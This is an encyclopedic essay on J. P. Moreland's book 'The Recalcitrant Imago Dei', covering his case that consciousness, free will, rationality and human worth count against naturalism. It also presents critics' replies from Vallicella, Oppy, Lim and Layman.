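# J. P. Moreland's "The Recalcitrant Imago Dei" and its case against naturalist accounts of persons

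## The book, its target and the form of its argument

*The Recalcitrant Imago Dei: Human Persons and the Failure of Naturalism* is a 2009 book by the American philosopher J. P. Moreland. Moreland argues that the existence of God explains features of human beings, including consciousness, free will and moral worth, that no purely physical account of the world can explain. *Imago Dei*, Latin for "image of God", is the doctrine that God made human beings in the divine likeness. Moreland reads it as a claim about what human nature contains.

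Moreland, born in 1948, earned a degree in physical chemistry before turning to theology and then philosophy. Biola University, a Christian university in California, lists him as Distinguished Professor of Philosophy at its Talbot School of Theology. Much of his work there argues that the soul exists.

Moreland's *The Recalcitrant Imago Dei* (2009) came out that April from SCM Press in London, in the Veritas series, which aims to keep theology in contact with other disciplines. The text runs to 180 pages before the notes. According to the contents list in a blog review by Wartick (2009), *Book Review*, the book opens with a fifteen-page chapter on the conflict between naturalism and theism. Later chapters cover consciousness, free will, rationality, the soul, and morality together with intrinsic value, and an appendix replies to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The chapters on rationality and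 the soul together take up 76 pages, more than two fifths of the whole. Much of the material was reused. Wartick had already read nearly all of the consciousness chapter elsewhere, chiefly in Moreland's *Consciousness and the Existence of God*, which Routledge had published shortly before.

### Six recalcitrant features

"Recalcitrant" means stubborn, and Moreland uses the word for facts that are hard to fit into a theory. He explained the title in a June 2009 interview with the Evangelical Philosophical Society (2009), an association of Christian philosophers. The Bible teaches that humans resemble God in having a will, consciousness and reason. If that is true, Moreland said, one would predict that people whose worldview starts from something non-spiritual will find those features "hard to explain or explain away". Borrowing the language of John's Gospel, he said that persons are much less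 surprising if the Logos (the divine word or reason) was there in the beginning than if there were only particles.

He listed six features:

- consciousness
- libertarian freedom, which is the power to act or refrain in exactly the same circumstances
- rationality
- a unified or simple self, one that stays the same through change and is not a collection of parts
- equal and intrinsic value
- moral action "of a certain sort"

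The book covers the six features in five chapters because value and moral action share the last one. Moreland claimed that the features are "rebutting defeaters" for naturalism and that they also confirm biblical theism to some degree. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a belief false, which counts against the belief more strongly than a reason to think its support weak.

In the second part of the interview, which the Evangelical Philosophical Society posted that July, Moreland said that a realist understanding of the *imago Dei* gives the philosopher an initial case for thinking the six features "real and irreducible". That case will persuade only Christian philosophers. For other readers, Moreland has to establish each feature on grounds that don't depend on scripture, and most of the book's detailed argument is devoted to this.

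In each of the main chapters, Moreland argues that some feature of persons is real and does not reduce to anything physical, that naturalism has no room for it, and that theism would lead us to expect it. For example, he argues that all people have equal worth. Naturalists cannot base this equality on intelligence or similar traits, he says, because people have those traits to different degrees, but a God who made everyone in the divine image could make them equal in worth. Layman (2011), in *Moreland, The Recalcitrant Imago Dei*, organizes nearly his whole summary around the question of why naturalism gives an inferior explanation of each feature.

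Moreland sometimes uses a stronger word than "inferior." On page 16, which the philosopher William Vallicella quotes in *J. P. Moreland on Human Persons and the Failure of Naturalism*, he calls naturalism "utterly incapable in principle" of explaining consciousness. One workable physical explanation, even a sketchy one, would refute that claim. The claim that naturalism is inferior could survive it, but Moreland would then have to show, feature by feature, that the theist's explanation is better. Wartick reads the consciousness chapter as an argument for God and the rationality chapter as mainly an argument against naturalism, so on his reading Moreland does not press the theistic side equally hard throughout.

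Moreland told his interviewer that a non-Christian can accept his whole analysis of persons as conscious, free, rational and so on. But he added that nobody gets "a free pass", because whoever accepts the analysis must give an account of how the world came to contain such beings, "including a creation account". The concession is a real one, since it separates the description of persons from the theology. The requirement is more contestable. An atheist who thinks persons are irreducible may doubt that there has to be an explanation of that kind, and Moreland needs the requirement to argue from the failure of naturalism to God.

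### What Moreland means by naturalism

The book's argument depends on Moreland's strict definition of naturalism. According to Vallicella, whose account follows the opening chapter closely, this definition combines a theory of knowledge, a history of how everything came about and an inventory of what exists.

Naturalism's theory of knowledge is scientism. In its strong form, "unqualified cognitive value resides in science and nothing else"; in its weak form, other subjects have some value, but far less. In both forms, philosophy has no authority independent of science. Scientism comes with a style of explanation that Moreland calls combinatorial and third-personal. Explaining a complex thing means showing how simpler things combine to make it, using only evidence that any observer could check from outside. This excludes what only the subject can report, such as how a headache feels.

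Moreland calls the history the "Grand Story". It runs from the bottom up, through physics, chemistry and evolutionary biology, and in it events cause other events according to laws. It leaves out agent causation, in which a person rather than an event starts something, and it leaves out purposes unless a mechanism underlies them. Moreland adds that the story is deterministic in two directions. Over time, the state of the universe and the laws fix what happens next, or at least its chances, and at any one time the small-scale facts settle the large-scale ones. Because this determinism covers chances too, a naturalist cannot make room for free will just by pointing to randomness in physics. A random event still falls under a law that sets its probability, and no agent has chosen it.

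The naturalist's inventory of what exists contains whatever a completed physics would mention, plus anything that depends on and is determined by those items. For each extra item, the naturalist must be able to show how it had to arise as small things combined into larger ones.

In the interview Moreland gave a blunter version, that "all that is real is physical". He presented it as the majority view among naturalists, and said naturalism amounts to this if its defenders claim that it explains things better than its rivals do. That condition is the best defence of so strict a definition, because someone who recommends naturalism for how much physics and biology explain can't very well also accept things that those sciences don't explain.

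### Terms from the philosophy of mind

Several technical terms recur in all the arguments. One is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If the principle is true, we can explain why a finger moved by tracing the movement back through muscle, nerve and brain, without appealing to anything non-physical. Vallicella explains that Moreland thinks naturalists must accept the principle because without it there could be no complete physical account of physical events.

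Property dualism is the view that mental properties are not physical properties, even if a brain has both. On this view, the painfulness of a pain is something more than the firing of neurons, but there need not be a soul that feels it. Substance dualism adds that a person is, or has, an immaterial soul distinct from the body. Moreland accepts both views, but he can argue for property dualism against physicalists without yet bringing in the soul, as he mostly does in the consciousness chapter.

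According to epiphenomenalism, physical states cause mental states, but mental states cause nothing physical. On this view, when you touch a hot stove, the pain plays no part in making your hand jerk back. Few people believe this about themselves, but property dualism and causal closure together strongly support it, because if the brain already supplies a sufficient physical cause for the movement, the pain is not needed to cause it. To conclude that the pain plays no part, one must also assume that the movement does not have two sufficient causes at once. Layman reports that Moreland takes this premise from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whose "exclusion argument" rests on it.

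Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role between inputs, other mental states and outputs. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state tends to result from bodily damage and tends to cause distress and wincing. This definition doesn't require neurons, so on this view a suitable computer could be in pain or believe that it is raining. Moreland comes closest to discussing computers when he argues against views of this kind. He relies there on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding any of them.

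### Which emergent properties a naturalist may accept

Many naturalists hope to account for the mind by calling it emergent. An emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack. Moreland replies by distinguishing seven kinds of emergence, and he says naturalists can accept only two of them.

One permitted kind consists of properties that anyone could deduce from facts about the parts. Moreland's example is fractals, and Vallicella's is the weight of a stone wall. Perhaps nothing else has ever weighed exactly what this wall weighs, but anyone could calculate its weight by adding up the weights of the stones. The other permitted kind is structural. No single atom has the property of being water, but that property just is a certain arrangement of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, so it adds nothing to the world beyond the atoms and their arrangement.

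The kinds he says naturalists must refuse begin where properties become *sui generis*, that is, of a new type altogether and not an arrangement of anything lower down:

- new properties that have no effects, such as a feeling that does nothing
- new properties that give a thing causal liabilities, meaning dispositions to be acted upon in certain ways
- new properties that give a thing active powers, so that it can start something and not merely react
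- egos, or selves, that are conscious, active and rational
- egos of that sort which also possess rights

The list runs from bare feeling to a bearer of rights, in much the same order as the chapters. Its lowest entry is the most surprising, because a feeling that has no effects might seem compatible with physics. Moreland denies that naturalists are entitled to even this, because his objection concerns where feelings come from as well as what they do. He writes on page 17 that if you start with matter and rearrange it, "all you will get is tweaked matter". Combining things produces only combinations, and he thinks a feeling is not a combination of anything.

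Vallicella, who sympathises with the argument, objects to the word "emergent", which Moreland applies to human persons as entities that naturalists cannot accommodate. In philosophy, Vallicella notes, what emerges comes from below, out of suitably organised matter. If God creates persons in the divine image, they come from above and are "precisely the opposite of emergent". He allows that Moreland may be using the word more loosely, for anything that comes into being or shows itself. The objection does not defeat the argument, because the scale still works as a list of what a naturalist would have to *call* emergent. But the word is ambiguous, and a reader could conclude that Moreland believes souls grow out of brains at some level of complexity, though nothing in his list of kinds commits him to that.

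A more serious worry is that Moreland may define naturalism too narrowly. Suppose someone holds that some mental properties are basic, as charge is basic, and that laws of nature tie them to brain states. She believes in no God, miracles or souls, and considers herself a naturalist. There are similar cases in ethics. Moral Apologetics' *Morality and The Recalcitrant Imago Dei*, a favourable review, mentions the philosopher Erik Wielenberg as a naturalist who thinks that objective moral features fit within a naturalistic picture of the world. By Moreland's definition, such people are not naturalists. If the definition alone excludes them, the book refutes a narrower view than its subtitle suggests.

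According to Layman's summary, Moreland does not rely on the definition alone but argues separately against naturalists who accept property dualism. Holloway Quarterly's *notes on jp morelands recalcitrant* (2015) report his view that naturalist accounts of mental properties beg the question, fall into epiphenomenalism or resort to panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. He has since continued to work on the problem, and Biola's list of his more recent papers includes "Making Precise Why a Naturalist Should Eschew Emergent Properties". The more liberal naturalist does give consciousness a place in her world, so Moreland has to argue that she leaves its place unexplained and that a theist can do better. This is the comparative claim again, and it is harder to establish than the charge that her world has no place for consciousness.

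### Reception

SCM Press printed endorsements from four philosophers. Charles Taliaferro called the book "a masterpiece", E. J. Lowe called it "a tour de force", and Howard Robinson thought Moreland had made a very good case that naturalism is "a non-starter" as a serious worldview. The fourth, Stewart Goetz, was hardly a detached judge, since Moreland draws on his argument that the self has no parts. Goetz later reviewed the book in *The God of consciousness* (2010) for the Christian journal *Philosophia Christi*.

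Most of the reviews appeared in Christian or theological publications. Crisp (2013) reviewed the book for the *Journal of Reformed Theology*. Gould (2010), in the *Journal of Theological Studies*, described its subject as features of "common-sense or folk ontology" that are hard to explain within evolutionary naturalism and causal closure. This description is less forceful than Moreland's, since a naturalist may well reply that folk ontology is mistaken. Layman, in *Faith and Philosophy*, admired the book's range but thought Moreland overestimated the force of his arguments in places. Vallicella judged that the case makes theism more reasonable than naturalism without compelling anyone to accept it.

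In a sympathetic review of *The Recalcitrant Imago Dei* for the *Pacific Journal of Baptist Research*, Ian Goodman complained that Moreland had squeezed a 300-page book into 180 pages, with highly technical language and very little background. He thought readers who did not already know the arguments would probably struggle.

Tom Clark, a naturalist, reviewed the book in the openly hostile *Tennis Without a Net*. He argues that gaps in current explanations of the mind are no evidence that naturalism has failed, given how many gaps science has closed. He also argues that supernatural explanations are empty because they don't have to meet the constraints that scientific ones do. The first objection works against Moreland only where he relies on what science has not yet explained. Where Moreland claims that a naturalist explanation is impossible in principle, further research is irrelevant,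 and Clark would need to show what is wrong with the arguments for that claim. The second objection is harder to answer, because even if naturalists fail to explain consciousness, a theist who says that God accounts for it still has to say how much that explains.

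## Consciousness as evidence against naturalism

Moreland sets out his argument from consciousness in eight steps on pages 22 and 23 of *The Recalcitrant Imago Dei*. Vallicella reproduces them in his review. In paraphrase they are:

1. Mental states exist, and they are not physical.
2. Something explains why they exist.
3. Explaining a thing by a person's powers and purposes (a personal explanation) is different from explaining it scientifically.
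4. The explanation of mental states is either personal or scientific.
5. It is not scientific.
6. So it is personal.
7. If it is personal, it is theistic.
8. So the explanation of mental states is theistic.

The argument concerns the mental states of humans and animals, not God's. It is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Many of the critics were answering other texts in which Moreland uses the same or very similar steps, chiefly the longer companion book, *Consciousness and the Existence of God*.

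### Are mental states physical?

Moreland supports premise 1 by listing features that mental states have and physical states seem to lack. A pain has a felt quality, which he thinks it makes no sense to ascribe to a pattern of electrical activity. A belief can be true or false, unlike a chemical reaction, and a thought can be about something, such as Paris, in a way that a neuron can't. It also makes little sense to ask how far the belief that Paris is in France is from the left ear, though we can ask this of a neuron. Finally, only the sufferer has direct access to a pain, whereas any neurologist with the right equipment can examine the brain.

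Moreland needs a principle called the indiscernibility of identicals to turn this list into an argument. If A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. So if a pain has a felt quality and no brain state has one, the pain is not a brain state, however reliably the two occur together.

Physicalists can accept the principle and deny that brain states lack the features. Graham Oppy, a naturalist philosopher at Monash University, does this in *Consciousness, Theism and Naturalism*. He agrees that people have experiences but holds that having one just is undergoing a certain neural process. If he is right, some brain processes feel like something to the person undergoing them. Privacy doesn't settle the matter either, because a person can know the same thing in two ways. Vallicella accepts the premise but doubts that aboutness supports it, since physical dispositions show something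 close to aboutness. A glass's fragility, for instance, is directed toward a shattering that may never happen.

Lim (2011), in *Zombies, Epiphenomenalism, and Personal Explanations*, points out that Moreland offers the standard reasons for premise 1 but then assumes it for the sake of argument. His intended audience is therefore naturalists who already believe in non-physical mental states, such as the philosopher David Chalmers. Moreland also hopes to put pressure on other naturalists. In *Oppy on the Argument from Consciousness*, Moreland (2011) says he wants naturalists to see that they ought to deny premise 1 and become strict physicalists, a position he expects more and more of them to find too hard to accept.

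### Do they need an explanation?

Vallicella considers premise 2 the easiest for an atheist to deny. Moreland offers little support for it beyond calling mental states and their links with the brain "puzzling phenomena that cry out for explanation" (page 24). Vallicella thinks an atheist who is convinced that God does not exist, perhaps by the amount of suffering in the world, could reasonably hold that mental states exist as a brute fact, meaning a fact with no explanation. Moreland can't object to brute facts as such, because he accepts that God exists without explanation. Vallicella adds that God presumably has mental states too, and asks why ours need an explanation if God's do not.

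In the 2011 rejoinder, Moreland answers with a test for which facts a theory may treat as basic. Something is "natural" for a theory if it is one of the theory's central entities or relevantly similar to them. Consciousness passes this test in theism, where the fundamental being is conscious, but not in naturalism, where the fundamental things are particles and fields. Moreland says that when a rival theory has a natural place for something, naturalists who simply call it basic are being ad hoc and begging the question. Oppy replies that only arguments can beg the question. A theory that takes consciousness as basic may be less simple than one that doesn't, but we have to weigh that disadvantage against all the others, including the disadvantage of believing in God.

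Philosophers still disagree about brute facts. Vincent Chan defends a "Presumption of Intelligibility" against Ståle Gundersen, who holds that consciousness may need no further explanation. Goff, in *Should Panpsychists Be Christians*, expects most secular panpsychists to accept a conscious universe as a brute fact, though he finds brute facts hard to accept himself. A presumption in favour of explanation seems reasonable, but it is only a presumption, and a theist who stops explaining at God also sets it aside.

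### Personal or scientific?

Vallicella illustrates premise 3 with a man named Wesson, who moves his trigger finger to kill Smith. A scientific explanation would trace the movement through nerves and muscles according to laws. A personal explanation cites Wesson, his ability to move his finger and his purpose in doing so, and it need not describe any mechanism.

Premise 4 is more doubtful, since there may be other options. Moreland considers panpsychism and the philosopher Colin McGinn's "mysterian" view that consciousness has a natural explanation that human minds cannot grasp (pp. 36–40). Vallicella finds Moreland's dismissal of both plausible. Panpsychism has since attracted more interest from theists. In *Minding Creation Response to Critics*, Leidenhag (2024) argues with Goff and Andrei Buckareff over whether panpsychism belongs with naturalism or theism.

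The two kinds of explanation might also be compatible. In *God, Consciousness, and Conjunctive Explanations*, Leidenhag notes that the argument from consciousness usually treats theistic and scientific explanations as competing, and she explores explanations that combine them. If God produced minds through a natural process that science could describe, theism would be true and premise 5 would be false. Moreland therefore needs to claim that science cannot explain consciousness at all, and he gives four reasons for this.

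### Why science cannot explain consciousness

Moreland begins with the uniformity of nature. Before there were minds, the universe contained only particles and waves in various arrangements, and physical and chemical reactions do not generally produce consciousness, though in brains they do. Scriptorium Daily's *The Argument from Consciousness*, which gives the same four reasons, asks how like causes can have such different effects when brains and other organs are all collections of cells. Vallicella adds that even within a brain, some states are conscious and others aren't. A naturalist will answer that a brain and a liver are organized very differently. To rule this out, Moreland has to assume that organization could never make the difference, which is his earlier claim that rearranged matter is still only matter.

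Moreland's next reason is that the link between brain and mind is contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. Philosophers often use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever happens in the body during pain. Two thought experiments support the idea that nothing requires this firing to go with pain rather than joy. A philosophical zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. In a case of inverted qualia (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), two people are in the same brain state, but one sees red where the other sees green. If such cases are possible, brain states do not necessitate feelings. But Moreland says on page 25 that a naturalistic causal explanation has to show that the effect was necessary.

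Vallicella notes that Moreland still needs to argue that what we can conceive is really possible. Oppy denies that it is in this case, because he thinks that if our world contains qualia, a physical duplicate of it would contain them too. Even if zombies are possible, contingency alone can't disqualify a scientific explanation, since basic physical laws may also be contingent and physicists use them to explain things without showing that they had to hold. Moreland also needs the claim that laws linking brains to feelings would be too unlike other natural laws for a naturalist to accept.

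Third, causal closure seems to make non-physical mental states epiphenomenal. Moreland thinks mental states undeniably have physical effects, so he concludes that naturalists cannot accept both non-physical mental states and causal closure.

Finally, Moreland argues that evolution cannot explain consciousness, because natural selection acts on what an organism does, not on what goes on inside it, so an animal that fled from predators unconsciously would survive just as well. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that mental states affect behaviour. If pain helps make an animal withdraw from a flame, selection can favour animals that feel pain. But this explanation depends on laws connecting pain with brains and behaviour, and selection did not produce those laws, so a narrower version of Moreland's argument still holds.

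### Does God's choice explain the correlations?

Moreland thinks a theist can explain the contingent link between brain and mind by saying that God freely chose which feelings would go with which brain states. Layman objects that this explains only why the link is contingent, not why God paired C-fibre firing with pain rather than, say, the taste of chocolate. Unless the theist can suggest a reason for the choice, she has no better explanation of that pairing than the naturalist.

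Cutter and Crummett's newer argument in *Psychophysical Harmony* supplies a reason of this kind. It starts from the fact that our feelings fit our behaviour. The brain state that makes us avoid harmful things goes with pain, which we have reason to avoid. The laws could conceivably have paired it with pleasure, and then we would avoid what felt good and feel cheerful while hurting the people we love. A good God would have reason to prevent that. On this view, the taste of chocolate would also be a bad fit for that brain state. Cutter and Crummett agree with the thought behind Layman's objection. They say that complicated laws are weak evidence for God unless the laws are valuable in some way, because otherwise God would be no more likely than chance to produce those particular laws.

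Békefi (2025), in *Bernáth's Theistic Arguments*, argues that the argument from psychophysical harmony can succeed without any assumptions about free will. *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) contends that our world is much less harmonious than the argument's defenders suppose. The argument also leaves some correlations unexplained. If everyone's experiences of red and green had been swapped from birth, our feelings might fit our behaviour just as well, so harmony gives God no obvious reason to choose one arrangement over the other.

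### Lim's dilemma

Two of Moreland's reasons for premise 5 are that zombies are possible and that epiphenomenalism is false. Lim argues that these conflict. Suppose there is a zombie world physically identical to ours. In our world, Lim burns a finger, feels pain and yells "ouch". In the zombie world, his twin's brain goes into the same state and the twin yells too, but feels nothing. The brain state is enough to produce the yell there, so the pain seems to contribute nothing to the yell here. Lim concludes that if zombies are possible, epiphenomenalism is true.

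Moreland could avoid this objection by saying that brain states necessitate feelings, but Lim thinks this would leave God with nothing to do. Lim borrows the philosopher Saul Kripke's image of God having just finished creating everything physical. God would still have to decide which feelings go with which brain states if the link between them were contingent, but not if it were necessary, because the feelings would already be there.

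Moreland (2012), in *God and the Argument from Consciousness*, replies that the argument could still work even if the link between brain states and minds were necessary. One could still ask why the universe contains the brain states that produce minds, and answer that a good God would want other persons to exist. Moreland himself thinks the link is contingent, so he doesn't need this version. It would also shift the question to how brains arose, and naturalists have a scientific account of that which most of his reasons for premise 5 don't address.

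His main reply is that zombies can be possible without epiphenomenalism being true. He describes two ways this could happen:

- The zombie has a body like ours but does not shout, because in our world the pain helps to cause the shout. The difference lies in a non-physical disposition to produce feelings, which God has added to matter in our world and has left out or blocked in the zombie's.
- The zombie does shout. In our world six extra dispositions are at work, and one of them prevents the brain state from causing the shout unless the pain takes part.

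Both stories are consistent, and they show that Lim's inference fails if physical duplicates can differ in non-physical dispositions. But the blocking disposition looks contrived, and Moreland admits that he is speculating. The story of the silent zombie is simpler. However, Moreland says that both of his zombies duplicate us in every physical event, and the silent one doesn't, because we shout and it does not.

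On either account a non-physical state affects a body, so causal closure is false. Lim objected that the naturalists Moreland wants to persuade will never grant this. Moreland answers that he isn't asking them to, because he starts from closure as the naturalist's own principle, derives epiphenomenalism from it, and rejects the principle because the result is absurd. That is a legitimate way to argue, but it will not persuade a naturalist who is willing to accept epiphenomenalism.

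In a later chapter, Lim suggests that Moreland might rescue the argument by adapting a solution from non-reductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. But if that solution reconciles irreducible mental causes with closure, naturalists can use it too, and Moreland loses his third reason for premise 5.

### From a personal cause to God

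Premise 7 takes the argument from a personal explanation to a theistic one, and Vallicella asks why the explanation couldn't be polytheistic, since several gods could have purposes and powers just as one god could. He also observes that Moreland wants to confirm biblical theism, but the argument supports at most a generic creator and doesn't favour the Christian Trinity over the strictly single God of Islam. Cutter and Crummett similarly concede of their own argument that harmony might be equally good evidence for a creator who is not all-powerful or all-good, or for a universe with a built-in tendency toward value and no creator at all.

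These objections limit the conclusion but do little to help the naturalist, since the existence of several gods would also refute naturalism. Moreland would need other evidence to argue for the God of the Bible in particular.

### The exchange with Oppy

Oppy's longest published criticism, *Critical notice of J.P. Moreland's Consciousness and the Existence of God* (2011), is about the companion book, not *The Recalcitrant Imago Dei*. Moreland's rejoinder appeared in the same volume of the *European Journal for Philosophy of Religion*.

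Oppy doubts that "God did it" explains much. He imagines European explorers who arrive in Australia, find that the inhabitants know advanced mathematics, and accept as an explanation that God already knew it. Moreland replies that the story is about how a culture developed abilities that people already had, while he is asking how minds came to exist at all. He adds that a personal explanation does not have to include how the agent did it.

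Oppy also asks why the emergence of consciousness from matter is more mysterious than the emergence of water's properties from hydrogen and oxygen. Moreland doubts that any chemical properties go beyond the kinds of emergence he thinks naturalists can accept. If some did, he would be willing to argue from them to God's existence as well.

The most useful part of the exchange is about probability. Lim, like Clark, had objected that the argument relies on gaps in science, and Moreland replies that he is claiming an impossibility in principle. A probabilistic version avoids the problem altogether, as *An F-Inductive Argument from Consciousness for Theism, Revisited* (2020) suggests. It asks only whether consciousness is more to be expected if God exists. Let T be theism, N naturalism, C the existence of consciousness and k our background knowledge, and read the upright bar as "given". Then:

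P(T|C,k) / P(N|C,k) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(C|T,k) / P(C|N,k)]

Once we take consciousness into account, the odds of theism against naturalism equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio. This ratio measures how much more strongly we should expect consciousness if theism is true than if naturalism is true.

Moreland gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that the prior odds are 100 to 1 against theism, and that consciousness has a probability of 0.5 if theism is true and 0.001 if naturalism is. The ratio of these probabilities is 500, so the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of theism. Now suppose that a naturalist treats consciousness as a basic feature of nature and changes only P(C|N,k), the probability of consciousness on naturalism, from 0.001 to 0.3. The ratio falls to about 1.7, and the odds become 60 to 1 against theism.

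Moreland says this probability "approximates zero" and can therefore outweigh a low starting probability for theism. But Oppy thinks the starting probability of theism also approximates zero. If the starting odds of theism were 1 to 1,000,000, the ratio of 500 would raise them only to 1 to 2,000. The result depends on which of the two probabilities is smaller, and neither philosopher says which one is.

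Oppy and Moreland also disagree about whether naturalism makes consciousness improbable. Oppy argues that if naturalism leaves it a brute fact whether consciousness exists, then naturalism doesn't make consciousness any less likely than it was already. Moreland concedes that a hypothesis can fail to explain something without making it improbable, but he argues that naturalism gives us positive reason to expect no consciousness. He cites the physicalist J. J. C. Smart, who found it unbelievable that physics should explain everything except sensations. He also cites a description of emergent properties as ones that nobody who had studied only simpler physical systems would have anticipated. But being unable to predict something is no reason to think it nearly impossible, just as being unable to predict a coin toss is no reason to think heads unlikely. So Moreland has to rely on his strict definition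 of naturalism, which does leave little room for irreducible feelings.

Page (2020), in *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness*, makes assumptions more favorable to atheism. He starts with theism and atheism equally probable. He puts the probability of consciousness at 0.75 on theism, since a perfectly good God might have created nothing, and at 0.5 on atheism, since many godless worlds might have laws that produce minds easily. Consciousness then raises the probability of theism only from 0.5 to 0.6, and Page calls this argument weak. He prefers a version that takes the actual laws of nature as given, which he thinks makes consciousness considerably less likely on atheism. His argument does not assume that mental states are non-physical, so a physicalist can't dismiss it by rejecting premise 1.

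Oppy thinks a naturalist can add consciousness to her list of basic things, because he defines naturalism only as the view that there are no supernatural causes. But adding it does not by itself raise the probability of consciousness given naturalism. In the first example, naturalism as a whole starts out 100 times as probable as theism. If only a thousandth of that probability belongs to versions that include consciousness, those versions start out a tenth as probable as theism. Even though consciousness is certain given those versions, the odds still come out at 5 to 1 for theism. To justify the figure of 0.3, the naturalist would have to show that such versions should have about three tenths of naturalism's probability before considering the evidence.

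Oppy (2011) points out in *Moreland on Consciousness* that the theist is in a similar position. Moreland does not explain God's consciousness in terms of anything else, or explain how it is connected with the rest of God's nature. At worst, Oppy says, the naturalist also leaves consciousness and its connection to the brain unexplained, so she is no worse off than the theist, and she is better off if she can reduce consciousness to something physical. Theism makes consciousness likely partly because it includes a conscious being from the start, and P(T) in the formula should already be lower because theism includes one.

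The parity is not exact, since a God who wants company gives us some reason to expect other minds, while a basic law linking brains to feelings does so only once we assume the law. Oppy thinks the added complexity of Moreland's theory outweighs this advantage, because Moreland needs two kinds of reality, causation and explanation where the naturalist needs one of each. Moreland holds that a simpler theory has no advantage if it describes the facts less accurately. Whether Oppy's theory is less accurate depends on whether non-physical feelings exist, as Moreland asserts in premise 1 and Oppy denies.

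## Free will, reasoning and the computer model of thought

In his chapters on free will and rationality, Moreland argues that people start their own actions and reach conclusions because they see reasons for them. A person could be conscious without being an agent, having thoughts and feelings while brain processes determined every decision, and Moreland thinks naturalism leaves people in roughly that position.

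### Two ways of being able to do otherwise

Suppose Maria raises her hand to vote for a motion. Most people would say she could have kept it down. Compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with determinism, take this to mean that she would have kept it down if she had wanted to. Moreland calls this a conditional ability and thinks freedom requires a categorical one. For him, Maria acted freely only if she had the power to raise her hand and the power to refrain, with her desires, her brain and the rest of the world exactly as they were.

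Moreland (1997), in *Naturalism and Libertarian Agency*, gives four conditions for a free act. The agent must be a substance, a unified thing that stays the same through change, with the power to bring about the act. She must use that power as a "first mover", which means that nothing earlier makes her use it. She must have been able to refrain. Finally, she must act for a reason, meaning a goal she is aiming at, and a causal chain of beliefs and desires cannot replace that goal.

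In a passage Clark quotes from pages 47 and 48 of the book, Moreland adds that neither an agent's motives nor her surroundings determine or even "fix the chances" of a free act. For naturalists, as Layman reports from page 48, physical conditions always "determine or fix the chances of the next event". Maria lacks the categorical ability if they determine the event, but she might seem to have it if they only fix its chances, since a 60 per cent chance that her hand goes up leaves a 40 per cent chance that it stays down.

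The philosopher Randolph Clarke made a proposal of this kind in 1993. In his account, earlier events give each option a probability, and the agent then causes one without changing the probabilities. Moreland objects that Clarke needs a law of nature by which anyone who acts with the capacity for reflective practical reasoning acts freely. He thinks such a law is too unlike other natural laws for a naturalist to accept, and that nothing in the history of matter explains it. It is also hard to see why an agent whose choices the laws did not constrain would keep so close to the physical probabilities. If Maria's situation occurred 1,000 times, each time with the same 60 per cent chance of her hand going up, it would go up about 600 times, and almost never fewer than 550 or more than 650.

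Turner (2009), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Naturalism*, also rejects the common view that libertarians need nothing beyond indeterministic physics. He directs his argument at libertarians who accept the Consequence Argument: if determinism is true, our acts follow from the distant past and the laws of nature, neither of which is up to us.

Moreland's evidence that people have the categorical ability is mostly introspective. On page 43 he says that people everywhere are "directly aware of themselves exercising active power". Clark replies that people cannot observe most of what happens in their own brains, so a fully caused decision could easily feel uncaused. If so, the feeling is weak evidence for either side. Moreland also asks where the idea of such freedom came from if nobody has ever experienced it. We can imagine a unicorn, he says, only because we have experienced horses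 and horns. But someone could form the idea of an uncaused choice in the same way, by combining the idea of a choice with the idea of something without a cause.

### The compatibilist reply

On a Biola University podcast in 2018, Moreland said that compatibilists change what it means to be free. They call a person free when he does what he wants, even if something else determined what he wants. Moreland imagined a scientist who puts an electrode in a sleeping man's brain and later presses a key to make him punch a passer-by. The man isn't responsible for the punch. A compatibilist can agree, because the punch, unlike an ordinary act, did not come from the man's own desires and judgement.

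A harder case for compatibilists is an electrode that gives the man a desire to punch the passer-by and leaves him to act on it. He does what he wants, and he would have refrained if he had wanted to, yet many people would still blame the scientist. Compatibilists usually respond by requiring more than this conditional ability, for example that the desire developed in a normal way or that the man could recognise reasons against acting on it. Moreland is right that the conditional ability is not enough, but this does not refute the more demanding versions of compatibilism.

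Clark adds that a choice independent of a person's motives would be arbitrary and no use to her. Moreland can answer that a free agent acts for reasons, but they don't force her to act. But suppose Maria had reasons to vote both for and against the motion, and voted for it. If everything about her was compatible with either vote, nothing about her explains why she acted on one reason rather than the other.

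### Kim's exclusion argument

Moreland's other main argument against naturalist free will does not depend on determinism. A free choice is a mental cause with physical effects, and Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument seems to show that a naturalist who thinks the mental is irreducible can't believe in such causes. Moreland has already used a short version of it to argue from causal closure to epiphenomenalism. Moreland (2013), in *Mental vs. Top-down Causation*, a later talk, discusses the fuller version. Suppose Ann notices that she is thirsty and decides to fetch some water. The argument then runs as follows:

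1. Ann's thirst depends on one brain state, and her decision depends on a later one. Each brain state is enough to guarantee the mental state that goes with it. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience.
2. Since the later brain state guarantees the decision, the thirst can bring about the decision only by bringing about that brain state.
3. The later brain state already has a sufficient physical cause, because the physical world is causally closed. Presumably this cause is the earlier brain state.
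4. Ann's thirst is not identical to the earlier brain state, because the mental is irreducible.
5. The later brain state does not have two sufficient causes.
6. So Ann's thirst causes neither the later brain state nor the decision.

Kim illustrates the second step with an example from the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards. The images in a mirror follow one another, but no image causes the next, because fresh light produces each one. Kim sums this up in what he calls Edwards's dictum: "vertical determination excludes horizontal causation". If Ann's mental states are like the images, her thirst comes before her decision but does not cause it.

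Moreland again takes it as certain that mental states cause things, and he rejects closure. A naturalist can reject irreducibility instead and say that Ann's thirst is the earlier brain state, so there is one cause under two descriptions. To rule this out, Moreland has to rely on premise 1 of his argument from consciousness, that mental states are not physical.

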